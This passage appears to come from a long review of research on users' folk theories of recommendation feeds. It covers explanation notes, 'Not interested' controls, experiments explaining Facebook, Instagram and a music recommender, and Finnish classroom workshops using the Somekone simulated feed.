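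An inaccurate note can do more harm than no note, because it looks like evidence from the company that runs the feed. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that her comments affect her TikTok feed and that they don't. She assumes that TikTok would show a note crediting her comments twice as often if comments did affect the feed. If she pays attention only to the videos that carry the note, each one doubles her odds, and after ten she is 99.9% sure. But if TikTok shows the note just as often to people who never comment, the ten notes are not evidence that comments matter. She can't discover this from her own account because she comments now and then, and the note looks false only to someone who never has.

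She may then start to produce evidence for her own theory. She comments on pottery videos to get more of them, and the video keeps playing while she types. TikTok registers a long watch, which Mosnar and colleagues found to be a strong signal, and recommends more pottery. She credits her comment. People with the valve theory of the thermostat make a similar mistake, but they don't have a label that confirms their theory, as she does.

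People may not question such notes even when they could. Springer and Whittaker describe research in which users of KnowMe, a program that inferred personality from social media posts, readily accepted its judgement over their own. They also cite experiments in which people rated entirely random output as moderately accurate. A TikTok user who reads that she commented on similar videos may assume that she did and forgot.

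### Buttons and topic lists

Users can also learn about a feed by trying to change it, if the controls work and they can see the effect. But Springer and Whittaker cite an experiment in which placebo controls, which only appear to adjust a news feed, made people more satisfied with the feed. A company could therefore improve its satisfaction scores with a button that does nothing. Placebo controls could also lead people to form theories about signals that don't exist, since anyone who presses such a button and likes the next few posts has reason to think it worked.

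Researchers testing a real button need a second feed for comparison, which ordinary users don't have. *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a study from Northeastern University, describes a way to create one on TikTok's mobile app. The researchers recorded what one automated account had watched and sent the same history to TikTok from several new accounts. These clones started with equally personalised feeds, and the researchers then made them behave differently.

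In a first test, all the clones had a history of watching cooking videos. Two kept watching them, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then marked it "Not interested". Over the next 200 videos per account, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for accounts with no history.

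The team then ran five experiments for each of three topics. Afterwards, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and went back to watching videos on the topic. The researchers called it a relapse if such an account got significantly more of these videos than one that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | "Not interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
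| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |

In the remaining runs, the button and skipping worked about equally well. Relapses were less common after "Not interested" than after skipping. They occurred after accounts had started watching the videos again, not because TikTok brought unwanted topics back by itself. This responsiveness is useful to someone whose interest in cooking has revived, but for someone trying to stay away from betting, a few moments of weakness could undo the effort of rejecting 200 videos' worth of recommendations.

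These results can be true even though TikTok users told interviewers that nothing they tried would get rid of wedding videos or diet tips. Most of those users had relied on swiping quickly, which was usually the weaker method in the audit. The "Not interested" button is easy to miss, because users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to find it. Even the audit's best result, a fall in cooking videos from 30.5% to 4.75%, left nine or ten in every 200 videos, so a user who wanted none could still conclude that the button is broken. The team also note that a measurable effect may fall short of what users expect.

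Other controls let users choose whole topics. In December 2025, RouteNote's *“Your Algorithm” lets Instagram users control their Reels algorithm* reported a new tool for Reels, Instagram's short videos. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* describes it as available in Reels, in the main feed and on the Explore page. The tool lists the interests Instagram has inferred for a user, who can add or remove topics. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that people would also be able to ask for moods, "vibes" and types of content.

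This tool goes further than a note under a single video, because it shows part of the profile behind the recommendations. But the list of topics may mislead users into thinking that the ranking system sorts videos by topic, which modern systems needn't do. A woman who removes "weddings" could still get videos of engagement parties, bridal make-up and honeymoons. She might think Instagram had ignored her, when it had applied the word more narrowly than she did. Cloned accounts would be a good way to test the tool. Researchers could remove a topic from one clone's list but not from another's, have both behave identically, and count the videos about that topic each one gets.

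Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Compass* that people rarely use the controls that platforms offer and find it hard to tell what those controls do. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people about their preferences while they watch. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to add video games to a list of things to avoid. To apply the list, it simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommendations, and it also adds and removes videos directly so that people see a change at once.

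Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people for ten days. One group used the full version, and the other used a version without prompts, in which they had to state their preferences and start the adjustment themselves. People with the full version refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, some of whom forgot the extension existed. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with the full version and 20.3% without the prompts.

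The trial was small, and it measured how well the feeds matched people's wishes rather than what people believed about YouTube. Users could get a feed that suits them better and still misunderstand how YouTube works. Compass's own changes appear immediately, so users can learn that stating a preference works. But they can't easily tell which videos Compass has inserted and which ones YouTube has recommended in response to the simulated viewing, so they could conclude that YouTube responds to their wishes much faster than it does.

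## Short explanations tested on adults

FeedVis showed people which posts Facebook had dropped and left them to work out why. Researchers can also tell people how a recommender works, and choose at random who gets the explanation. But most researchers who have done this then measured people's opinions of the system, not their beliefs about how it worked.

### Explaining Facebook's News Feed

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) reports an online experiment that compared ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed. Notes on the paper at jzhao.xyz describe two broad types. "How" explanations describe how a system arrives at its recommendations, including what data it uses. "Why" explanations justify the system and give the motives behind it, but don't disclose how it works.

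The woman who never saw her friend's posts might learn from a "how" explanation that Facebook predicts which posts she will like or comment on and puts those first. She might learn from a "why" explanation that her friends post more than she could read, and that Facebook wants her to see what matters most to her. She would learn from either one that Facebook selects posts, but only the "how" explanation would help her guess whether commenting on her friend's photos might bring that friend's posts into her feed.

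All the explanations made participants more aware of how News Feed works and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. Participants didn't necessarily feel more in control, since an explanation can also show people how little control they have. If explanations that left out the mechanism raised awareness too, the measure probably captured more than knowledge of the mechanism, such as knowing that Facebook selects posts at all.

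The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct, or how sensible and consistent it was. One likely reason is that people can't judge a selection without seeing what it left out. The woman could understand that Facebook ranks posts by predicted engagement and still not know whether it was right to drop her friend's posts. She would need to read the missing posts, as FeedVis let people do.

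Performance figures don't seem to fill this gap. In Germany, 25 professional journalists each trained a news recommender by rating stories, then saw its accuracy, a list of its right and wrong predictions, and the keywords that influenced it most. On average, they rated all of these as unhelpful, and 60% said they understood the recommendations "not very well" or "not well at all". The study had no comparison group without explanations, so the journalists might have understood even less without them. Still, an accuracy figure only shows how often a recommender is right, not why it picked a certain story.

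### An infographic and a look at one's own data

An explanation may mean more to people who can connect it with data about themselves. David Silva, Chan Chen and Ying Zhu tested this idea in October 2019 and published the results in 2022. They recruited American Instagram users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 386 of them.

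Silva, Chen and Zhu randomly assigned each participant one of two infographics and one of two tasks, which made four groups. The infographic was about either social media algorithms or social media trends. After seeing it, participants did their task on their own Instagram account. Some looked up the interests that Instagram had inferred about them for advertising, which few people had ever seen. The others described the first five posts on their Explore page.

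Participants rated nine statements, such as "Algorithms are fair", on a scale from 0 to 6 at the start and end of the experiment. Their average attitude was 3.11 before and 3.10 after. Neither the algorithm infographic nor the advertising interests had a significant effect, and combining them had no significant additional effect. The infographic's estimated effect was a rise of 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.17, which rules out all but a small average effect. Attitudes changed by 0.14 points less favourably among people who opened Instagram on a phone than among those who used a computer, a larger difference than the infographic's estimated effect.

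Chung suggests in *When knowing more means doing less* that knowledge of algorithms may make people cynical. The infographic did not lower people's opinion of algorithms, so a little knowledge is probably not enough to have this effect. But months of reading about algorithms could have a different effect.

An average near zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. Silva, Chen and Zhu measured "power usage", which is roughly how confident people are with technology and how much they expect to control it. Among people who saw the algorithm infographic, the most technically confident became more positive about algorithms if they then described Explore posts, and more negative if they looked up their advertising interests. This three-way interaction, in which the effect of each treatment depended on the other treatment and the person's confidence, was statistically significant (*p* =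 0.004), but the changes were smaller than half a point. The whole model, which included device type and how often people took part in online discussions, explained only about 5% of the variation in attitude change.

Silva, Chen and Zhu think that confident users expect a lot of control over technology and were disappointed by what Instagram had inferred about them. People who were less satisfied with their list of interests did become more negative. But the confident users weren't significantly less satisfied than anyone else, so disappointment with the list doesn't explain why they reacted differently. Another possibility is that confident users already had a theory of how Instagram works and fixated on the flaws they saw, as some of Springer and Whittaker's participants did with the E-meter. Silva, Chen and Zhu had asked whether power usage would make a difference but hadn't predicted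 how, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

We can't tell from these findings whether participants' folk theories changed. The researchers asked knowledge questions only before showing the infographic, to check whether prior knowledge affected the results.

People can learn from an explanation without changing their attitudes. Silva, Chen and Zhu cite a 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, who explained a decision-making algorithm to people in several ways. Showing them its inner workings and letting them interact with it each improved their understanding, but neither affected how much they trusted its decisions.

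### Fifteen minutes on how a music recommender works

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested people's knowledge of the mechanism itself, using music rather than a feed. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that picked songs for each user from a library of more than 36,000. Users started a station by naming an artist. They could then rate songs, tell AuPair that a song was too mellow, or give it general instructions, such as to prefer garage rock or never play anything from the 1980s.

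The 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one had any background in computer science. They all got a 15-minute tutorial on how to use AuPair. The researchers randomly chose 30 of them for another 15 minutes on how it worked, with illustrated examples. These participants learned which acoustic features AuPair could detect in a song, where it got the words it used to describe artists (music charts and Facebook pages, among other sources), and how it determined that two artists were similar.

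For that last step, AuPair relied on a measure called tf-idf, which gives more weight to words that distinguish an artist from others. In a common version, the weight of a word for an artist is

weight = *f* × ln(*N* / *n*)

Here *f* is how often the word appears in descriptions of the artist, *N* is the number of artists in the library and *n* is the number whose descriptions contain the word. AuPair had about 5,300 artists. Suppose "oldies" appears in descriptions of 1,000 of them and "Merseybeat", the style of the early Beatles, in descriptions of ten. If both words appear equally often in descriptions of the Beatles, "Merseybeat" gets nearly four times the weight. A user who understands this will ask for Merseybeat to hear music like the Beatles', because asking for oldies may bring up Elvis.

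After the tutorial, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also said how many of the options they could rule out. Kulesza and colleagues combined the answers into a score:

score = *c*₁*k*₁ + *c*₂*k*₂ + … + *c*₆*k*₆

Each *c* is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and each *k* is the person's confidence, from 1 to 4. Scores can range from −24 to 24, and a confident wrong answer lowers the score more than an unsure one. Participants then used AuPair at home and came back on the fifth day to answer the same questions. Nobody had told them which of their first answers were right.

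The group that had learned how AuPair worked scored significantly higher on both days, whether or not the researchers took confidence into account. Judging by the published test statistics, the gap was about 0.8 standard deviations on the first day and nearly 1.0 on the fifth. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average taught participant outscored about four in five untaught participants. Neither group's average changed significantly between the two days, so the taught group kept what it had learned, and the untaught group didn't learn it by using AuPair.

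The untaught group did become more confident, though. On the first day, its members rated their certainty about how AuPair worked at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the taught group. By the fifth day, the untaught group had reached 5.25 and the taught group was at 5.3. Self-ratings alone would have suggested that five days of use had taught people about as much as the tutorial. This fits Chung's idea that people mistake familiarity for understanding, and here the change was measured in the same people over time.

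### Whether knowing more helped

The extra lesson didn't make people more satisfied with AuPair's playlists. Kulesza and colleagues put more emphasis on participants whose scores improved between the first day and the fifth. These participants were more likely to say that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort, and they spent less time adjusting it.

But the researchers didn't control whose understanding improved. Participants whose early adjustments worked may have been encouraged to pay more attention, and so learned more. Kulesza and colleagues argue against this explanation. People who made more adjustments improved more in the taught group (a correlation of 0.39) but not in the untaught group (0.01), so they conclude that making adjustments isn't enough to improve understanding. With only 30 and 32 people in the groups, however, the difference between these correlations could easily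 be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.13 on a standard test).

The evidence that the lesson made people more confident with computers in general is also weaker than the reported result suggests. Confidence rose in 22 of the 30 taught participants and 16 of the 32 untaught. The researchers got a significant result by comparing the taught group with an even split, but comparing the two groups directly gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

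The explanation did not seem to burden people, as both groups found AuPair about equally demanding to use. When participants chose negative words to describe it, those who knew how it worked tended to pick "simplistic" and "annoying", while the others were more likely to pick "confusing" and "overwhelming".

The better scores are strong evidence that ordinary adults can learn how a recommender works in 15 minutes and remember it for several days, but much weaker evidence that a lesson can replace a folk theory. AuPair was new to everyone, so participants may have had theories about similar services, but they had none about AuPair that they had relied on for years. Someone who has used Facebook since school may have many reasons to believe that a silent friend is avoiding her, and a lesson would have to outweigh them all.

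Kulesza and colleagues conclude that incorrect models are hard to shift once people have built them, but they didn't try to correct the untaught group. Its members used AuPair at home, and it gave them no explanations, so their scores don't show how they would have responded to a lesson on the fifth day. The conclusion may still be true. Tullio and colleagues found that office workers tried to fit contradictory evidence into their existing beliefs about a system that predicted when they were free to talk.

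The lesson also closely matched the test. The researchers built the lesson by going through everything a user could do in AuPair and describing how the recommender would respond, and participants then answered questions about which action to take. A feed would be harder to teach this way because it mostly infers what people want from what they do, whereas AuPair took direct instructions about what to play. The company running the feed may also change how it makes those inferences a month after the lesson.

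### Explanations and controls on an invented video app

More recent experiments have again studied social media, but not people's beliefs about how recommendation works. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency*, showed 240 people a fictitious short-video platform. Versions of the platform differed in whether they explained their recommendations and whether they let users control them. The researchers also compared people with high and low algorithm literacy.

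Both features made the platform seem more transparent and legitimate, and made people more satisfied with it. Literacy made a significant difference only when the platform had at least one of them. Moon and colleagues interpret this as a new digital divide, in which people who already know about algorithms benefit more from explanations than people who don't.

If that is right, explanations may be least helpful to the people who need them most. But the study seems to have measured participants' existing literacy rather than changed it, so age, education or an interest in technology could explain the difference. There were also only about 30 people in each of the eight combinations of features and literacy, which is few for detecting how three factors interact.

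Perceived transparency also doesn't measure understanding, since even a false explanation, like TikTok's notes about comments, can make a feed seem more transparent. Moon and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought the recommendations depended on, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations on the fictitious platform improved people's theories.

A randomised trial on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, was designed mainly to measure whether users switched off personalised recommendations and how much time they spent on the app. The researchers also planned to ask about well-being, polarisation and attitudes to the algorithm. According to the trial's registration, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, the intervention was to run from 25 May to 1 June 2025. The control group was to read an unrelated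 text of similar length, so that any difference between the groups would come from what the texts said.

Switching off personalisation is a more demanding measure than agreeing with a statement, because the user has to give something up. It is still little evidence of how she thinks the feed works, since she may only have learned that she could turn the recommendations off.

### Which experiments could detect a lasting change

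The experiments differ in what they measured, whom they compared and how long they waited.

| Experiment | Outcome | Comparison | Setting and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rader and colleagues | Awareness and judgements of the feed | Different explanations of the same feed | Online experiment |
| Silva, Chen and Zhu | Attitudes to algorithms | Unrelated infographic, other Instagram task | Online, before and straight after |
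| Kulesza and colleagues | Knowledge of the mechanism | Tutorial on use only | In person, straight after and on the fifth day |
| Moon and colleagues | Perceived transparency, legitimacy, satisfaction | Versions without explanations or controls | Fictitious video platform |
| Douyin trial | Switching off personalisation, time spent | Unrelated text of similar length | Real app, one-week intervention |

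Only Kulesza and colleagues tested what people knew about the mechanism and tested them again days later, so only their experiment could have detected a lasting difference in knowledge. But they didn't test anyone before the tutorial. The groups' averages can still be compared because participants were randomly assigned, but without an earlier test we can't tell whether anyone gave up an existing theory or learned something where they had none. The control group also spent 15 minutes less with a researcher, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention.

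Silva, Chen and Zhu had the better control group and did ask participants knowledge questions beforehand. If they had repeated those questions afterwards, they could have measured an immediate change in beliefs. They would have had to contact participants again weeks later to show that the change lasted.

Even a delayed test can miss a folk theory that survives alongside the taught one. A Facebook user might correctly answer that the feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, and the next day decide that a friend who has gone quiet must be annoyed with her. Researchers could catch this by asking about ranking directly and also asking, without mentioning algorithms, why a friend might have gone quiet. Popowski and colleagues have already built feeds whose rules they knew and had people predict the rankings, although they never told participants how the feeds worked. Teaching the rule to a randomly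 chosen half of participants would show how much an explanation adds to what people learn from looking at a feed.

Such a trial would need many more people than Kulesza and colleagues had. Suppose 30% of users would explain the friend's silence correctly without a lesson and 40% would do so a month after one. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group at the end of the month to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 30% dropped out during the month, they would have to start with about 1,000 people in all.

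## Teaching recommendation mechanisms in the classroom

A teacher who explains Instagram to 14-year-olds has a harder job than the researchers who explained AuPair, because many pupils have used feeds for years and already have their own explanations for what they see. Physics and astronomy teachers have long faced the same difficulty. Researchers on learning study it as conceptual change, the replacement or reorganisation of an everyday belief by a taught one.

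### Why everyday beliefs survive lessons

In 1992, the psychologists Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer published interviews with American schoolchildren about the shape of the Earth. Many of the children said it was round. But when the interviewers asked where people live, some described a hollow ball with people standing on flat ground inside it. The hollow ball let these children reconcile what adults had told them with their own experience that the ground is flat and that things fall down.

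Vosniadou calls such a blend a synthetic conception. In her account, children fit new information into what they already believe and revise those beliefs only slowly. Drawing on her work, Vartiainen, Pope and colleagues (2024) add in *Classroom Activities and New Classroom Apps for Enhancing Children’s Understanding* that everyday beliefs can persist through many years of instruction, and that someone who has learned the scientific idea may keep the everyday one alongside it.

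Michelene Chi, another psychologist, distinguishes kinds of conceptual change by what the learner has to give up. A single false belief is the easiest to correct. A pupil who thinks that a feed shows every post can learn otherwise from one sentence. A flawed mental model is harder to correct because it contains several beliefs that support one another. The hardest error to correct is putting something in the wrong category, as many pupils do when they think heat is a substance.

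Understanding collaborative filtering may also require a change of category. A pupil may imagine the feed as something like a person who looks at a picture, understands it and decides that she would like it. She has to see a recommendation instead as the result of a pattern in what many people did, which nobody needs to have understood or intended. Telling her about more kinds of data won't necessarily produce that change.

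Khan, Pennington and Knijnenburg (2026), in *A Pedagogically Demonstrative Model Visualizing the Pathway from Online Interactions*, recorded an example of a blended belief about personalisation. They showed six people aged 15 to 19 an interactive diagram of one researcher's data. Lines connected sources such as web searches and YouTube to the interests a language model had inferred from them, and those interests to products it recommended. Participants could switch off a source and see which inferences disappeared.

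One 16-year-old thought that Instagram collected data through the hashtags on posts. When the researchers asked how data from several services could contribute to one recommendation, as the diagram showed, he suggested that "hashtags can be, like, transferred to, like, other sites", such as Gmail or YouTube. He had accepted the new fact and used his old theory to explain it. Someone who believes this might wrongly think that watching a video without hashtags gives the service no data.

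### Two workshops in Finland

In spring 2024, Vartiainen and colleagues taught 209 pupils aged 11 to 15 in 12 classes in Finland. Of these pupils, 129 were in grade 5 and 80 in grade 8. Each class had two workshops of one and a half to two hours, led by a researcher who had taught in primary school. The workshops covered the data that platforms collect, the profiles they build from it, engagement and recommendation.

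The first workshop centred on a game about a mystery social media user called X. The teacher's screen revealed one clue at a time, such as a song X had listened to or a place X had been. Working in pairs, the pupils built a profile of X on their own devices and revised it after each clue. The class then compared the profiles on the projector, and pupils could see that others had drawn different conclusions from the same clues. Finally, they listed the data that social media could collect about them, what someone could infer from it and what the inferences might be used for.

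In the second workshop, the pupils used Somekone, a simulated image feed whose name means "social media machine". The teacher then talked about the effects of commercial tracking and recommendation, and the pupils wrote letters to decision-makers about what they thought should change.

### What a pair of pupils sees

*An Educational Tool for Learning about Social Media Tracking, Profiling, and Recommendation* (Pope, Kahila and colleagues, 2024) illustrates Somekone with two pupils, Jarmo and Anna. Jarmo scrolls through pictures in an Instagram-like app on his phone. Anna's phone is connected to his and shows her what the system does with his actions.

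1. **Data.** Jarmo comes to a picture of a microphone. He reacts with a heart-eyes emoji, comments, shares the picture with friends and follows its creator. Anna sees these actions appear in a log, together with an engagement score of 10 out of 10. In another example, a user who looks at a picture for 7.1 seconds and likes it produces a score of 3. The log records viewing time even if the user presses nothing.
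2. **Profile.** Every picture has topic labels, and Jarmo's engagement with a picture raises his rating for its labels. Anna sees a word cloud in which his top topics are *musiikki* (music) and *taiteellinen* (artistic). She can also see which pictures and actions put them there.
3. **Recommendations.** Anna can look at the next five pictures before they reach Jarmo, with a reason for each. The first is a studio mixing desk in neon colours. Somekone chose it because it closely matches his interest in music and hasn't appeared in his feed recently.

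Meanwhile, the projector shows the whole class as a network, with similar pupils close together. Somekone stores each pupil's tastes as a list of numbers, one for each label, and compares two pupils with a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two pupils' ratings, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings in *a*. Suppose Jarmo's ratings are 4 for music, 3 for art and 0 for sport. A classmate with ratings of 8, 6 and 0 has a similarity of 1, the highest possible, because she likes the same things in the same proportions, even though she has been more active. A classmate with ratings of 0, 3 and 4 has a similarity of 0.36.

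Somekone finds candidates for Jarmo's feed among pictures that similar pupils engaged with, pictures with labels he likes, and pictures that people often engage with in the same session. Occasionally it adds a random one. Jarmo may therefore get a picture because of a classmate he has never followed. Pupils can see from this that the system can recommend pictures without understanding them. Chi's theory suggests that they need to make this change of category.

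The developers, Pope, Kahila and colleagues, describe further features in a later paper, *An XAI Social Media Platform for Teaching K-12 Students AI-Driven Profiling* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). A heat map shows which of the 727 pictures a user is likely to see and which they will probably miss. Pupils can change the algorithm's settings, for instance by turning off personalisation, and watch the map change.

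Somekone is much easier to explain than a real feed. Its developers built it from a few readable parts, so it can show the main reason for each recommendation. The profile is a cloud of hashtags, and a pupil who already believes that Instagram works through hashtags could take this as confirmation unless the teacher points out that the system can also work without hashtags.

### What the pupils wrote a week later

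The pupils answered three questions about a fictional Instagram user, also called Jarmo, before the first workshop and again about a week after the second. The researchers sorted the answers into categories from least to most advanced. The table gives the shares in the lowest and highest categories, out of 183 pupils before the workshops and 191 after them.

| Question | Type of answer | Before | After |
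|---|---|---|---|
| How does Instagram learn what Jarmo is like? | Absent, or names no data | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| | Detailed account of many kinds of data | 9.8% | 30.9% |
| How do other users affect what it recommends to him? | Absent, irrelevant or wrong | 57.4% | 35.6% |
| | Explains the role of similar users | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| How does it get him to spend more time there? | Absent or irrelevant | 22.4% | 13.1% |
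| | Explains profiling, emotional reactions or similar mechanisms | 0.5% | 9.4% |

The two age groups made similar progress in describing data. Detailed answers rose from 6.0% to 26.4% in grade 5 and from 16.7% to 38.6% in grade 8. On the role of similar users, the older pupils improved far more, from 3.0% to 28.6%, compared with 2.6% to 9.1% in grade 5. This may be because pupils can describe data mostly by adding items to a list, while collaborative filtering requires a new kind of explanation.

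After the workshops, one eighth-grader explained collaborative filtering very well. The pupil said Instagram might show dog posts to Jarmo, who likes cats, "because other people who like cats have also liked dogs", and added that ice hockey fans often like soccer because both are sports. Collaborative filtering doesn't depend on both being sports, so even this answer seems to combine what was taught with the more intuitive idea that a feed matches similar subjects.

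In other answers, an old theory persisted after the workshops. Before the workshops, a fifth-grader explained the influence of other users by writing that "Users try to make more content of the kind Jarmo likes". The researchers put this in the lowest category, as an intuitive but incorrect folk theory. After the workshops, a fifth-grader, not necessarily the same one, wrote that if Jarmo likes, comments or follows, the person who made the content "may make more content like that". This is much the same theory, and it still doesn't explain how Instagram chooses among existing posts. But the answer includes the interactions the pupils had studied, and the researchers put it in the second-highest category.

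Some pupils may therefore have moved up the scale by learning new terms for what they already believed. This probably had little effect on the main result, because the large rise was in the highest category, while the share of answers in the second-highest hardly changed (from 16.4% to 17.8%). The lowest category also contains answers that are true but beside the point. One fifth-grader wrote after the workshops that Instagram remembers the car pictures Jarmo has watched and recommends more of them. That is a reasonable theory of how a user's own engagement shapes recommendations, but it leaves out the role of other users.

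Progress on the third question was smaller than it appears in the table. The most advanced answers became more common, but answers in the category just below, which explained that Instagram uses Jarmo's data to target content, fell from 9.3% to 6.3%. Together, the two categories rose only from 9.8% to 15.7%. The most common answer both times was that Instagram shows Jarmo things he likes, with no explanation of how it learns what he likes.

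The pupils also rated 11 statements about their "data agency", roughly their ability and willingness to make informed decisions about their digital lives. Average ratings rose on all 11, and nine of the increases were statistically significant. The effect sizes below are Cohen's *d*, which expresses a change in the average in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What the statement was about | Agreed before | Agreed after | Effect size |
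|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how social media collects information | 65% | 91% | 0.63 |
| Recognising that platforms try to maximise use | 65% | 87% | 0.54 |
| Knowing how recommendation works | 52% | 80% | 0.46 |
| Awareness that other users affect one's recommendations | 51% | 73% | 0.44 |
| Knowing what platforms can use the information for | 51% | 73% | 0.40 |

After the workshops, 80% of pupils thought they knew how recommendation works, but only 16.2% explained the role of similar users in their written answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a pupil can know something about recommendation without mentioning similar users. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many pupils gained more confidence than understanding. Chung also found this pattern among young adults.

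### Whether the workshops caused the gains

Vartiainen and colleagues describe no comparison group, so we don't know how pupils would have answered the second time without the workshops. The pupils had already seen the questions and may have thought about them or discussed them with friends. The untaught AuPair users give a rough idea of how answers can change without teaching, since their confidence rose over five days while their scores stayed about the same. The Finnish pupils' written explanations are therefore probably better evidence of learning than their ratings of their own agency.

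Pupils also probably learned about the role of similar users, since 31 explained it after the workshops and only five had before. That increase is too large to put down to chance. But the workshops may not account for all of it, because the same researchers had taught these classes in spring 2023 as part of their work on AI education. Those earlier lessons may have made the workshops easier to follow, in which case pupils without them would learn less. The earlier lessons had evidently not taught most pupils how other users affect a feed, since 57.4% gave no correct answer to that question at the start of the 2024 workshops.

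*Scoping review of research on evidence-based digital media interventions for youth* covers 131 evaluations of programmes for young people or their caregivers, and 68.7% reported a statistically significant improvement on at least one intended outcome. A study that measures many outcomes can easily meet that standard by chance. If an evaluation measured 11 independent outcomes of a programme that had no effect, it would have a 43% chance of finding a significant result on at least one. Significant gains on nine out of 11 can't plausibly be luck, but statistical significance alone doesn't show whether the lessons caused them or something else that happened between the two tests did.

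The test also matched the lessons closely. One fifth-grader's detailed answer about data listed posts that Jarmo had reacted to, liked, followed, commented on or shared, which are the actions available in Somekone. The pupil may have understood how platforms collect data, or may have remembered the buttons in Somekone. The second question also helped pupils by asking how other users influence Jarmo's recommendations, which reveals that they do. A pupil who answered it well might not think of other users when wondering about a strange video in their own feed.

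A week is too short to show that a new belief has lasted. The researchers also tested pupils six months after the workshops and found that the improvements generally remained, particularly in pupils' understanding of data traces, according to *How AI shapes your feed*, a report on the Finnish team's seminar by the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British educational charity. This is encouraging, because pupils who had only memorised the lesson would probably have forgotten much of it. But the report gives no figures and mentions no comparison group. If pupils retained the knowledge of data best, they may have forgotten more of the harder idea of recommendation through similar users.

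None of these tests measured what pupils did on their real feeds. Revealing Reality's *Under the influence* describes British lessons designed after interviews and diary tasks with 20 young people. It warns that children who can think critically don't always do so while using their feeds. Similarly, Khan and colleagues' six participants understood personalisation better after using the diagram but expected to change their behaviour little, because they saw the platforms as unavoidable.

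A randomised trial would settle the question of cause, but in a school it usually has to assign whole classes, because pupils in the same class talk to one another. Classmates also tend to be alike, which reduces the amount of information each extra pupil adds. With classes of equal size, the effective number of pupils is

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of pupils, *m* is the number in each class and *ρ* is the correlation between classmates' results. If *ρ* were 0.1, the 209 pupils in 12 classes would provide about as much information as 79 pupils assigned individually. A trial would therefore need many more classes. Half of them could have the lessons later so that no pupil misses out.

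Such trials are feasible. *Enhancing adolescents’ emotion regulation in the social media context* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned groups of adolescents to a social media literacy programme. That trial concerned how they manage their emotions, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of lessons on how recommendation works.

### Doing the algorithm's work by hand

Pupils can also learn about ranking without software. *The Beatles with the Lower Score, it Breaks my Heart*, by Grosman, Jacques and Collard, describes "In the shoes of an algorithm", a two-hour pen-and-paper game for about 20 players aged 14 or over. Researchers at the University of Namur in Belgium created the game with a local youth media organisation. Three groups each receive data about music videos and invent a rule for ranking them. One group might get the age, gender and location of each video's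 viewers, and another its numbers of views, likes and comments. Each group then applies its rule by hand to new data, which arrives about every five minutes.

In one session, players had to recommend videos to a fictional teenager called Juliette. One proposed adding the percentage of a video's viewers who were Juliette's age to the percentage who lived in her country. In a made-up example, a video with 40% and 10% would score 50 and beat one with 25% and 20%, which would score 45. Another player objected that the rule worked for only one singer, until the educator explained that they could apply it to any video. The group had found the difference between judging one video and writing a general procedure, which is close to an algorithm.

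The players also discovered that a rule can produce results its makers dislike. The study's title comes from a player dismayed by the Beatles' low score. Another group argued about whether comments should count. One student pointed out that 450,000 comments could all be negative, and another replied that they would still show the video had caught people's attention. When someone mentioned that comments earn creators more money on YouTube, a third said, "we are not forced to copy Youtube's policy".

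This argument makes it clear that people at a company decide what a feed should reward, which Somekone's log doesn't show by itself. At the end, the groups vote for the best algorithm. An educator playing YouTube's chief technology officer then judges the algorithms as a platform might, so players can compare what they wanted from a recommendation with what a company wants.

It is less clear what players believe afterwards. Grosman and colleagues attended nine sessions and analysed two in detail, one with 16-year-old pupils and one with university students aged about 20. They looked for moments when players drew on their own experience, met an obstacle or argued over a decision, and treated these as possible signs of learning. They didn't test players before and after. The transcripts show that players could reason well about ranking with an educator's help, but they may have already held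 some of these ideas. One player had learned from an influencer that longer videos can carry more advertising. Skilful students also often did the presenting, so the discussions provide less evidence about the others.

The game leaves out machine learning, as Grosman and colleagues acknowledge. Players write a formula themselves, so they could conclude that engineers at YouTube decide how much a viewer's age or location counts, although a model usually learns this from past behaviour. A teacher could correct this by using the game to teach about the weights that engineers do choose, and Somekone to teach about the data and the similar users.

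### Wider use in schools

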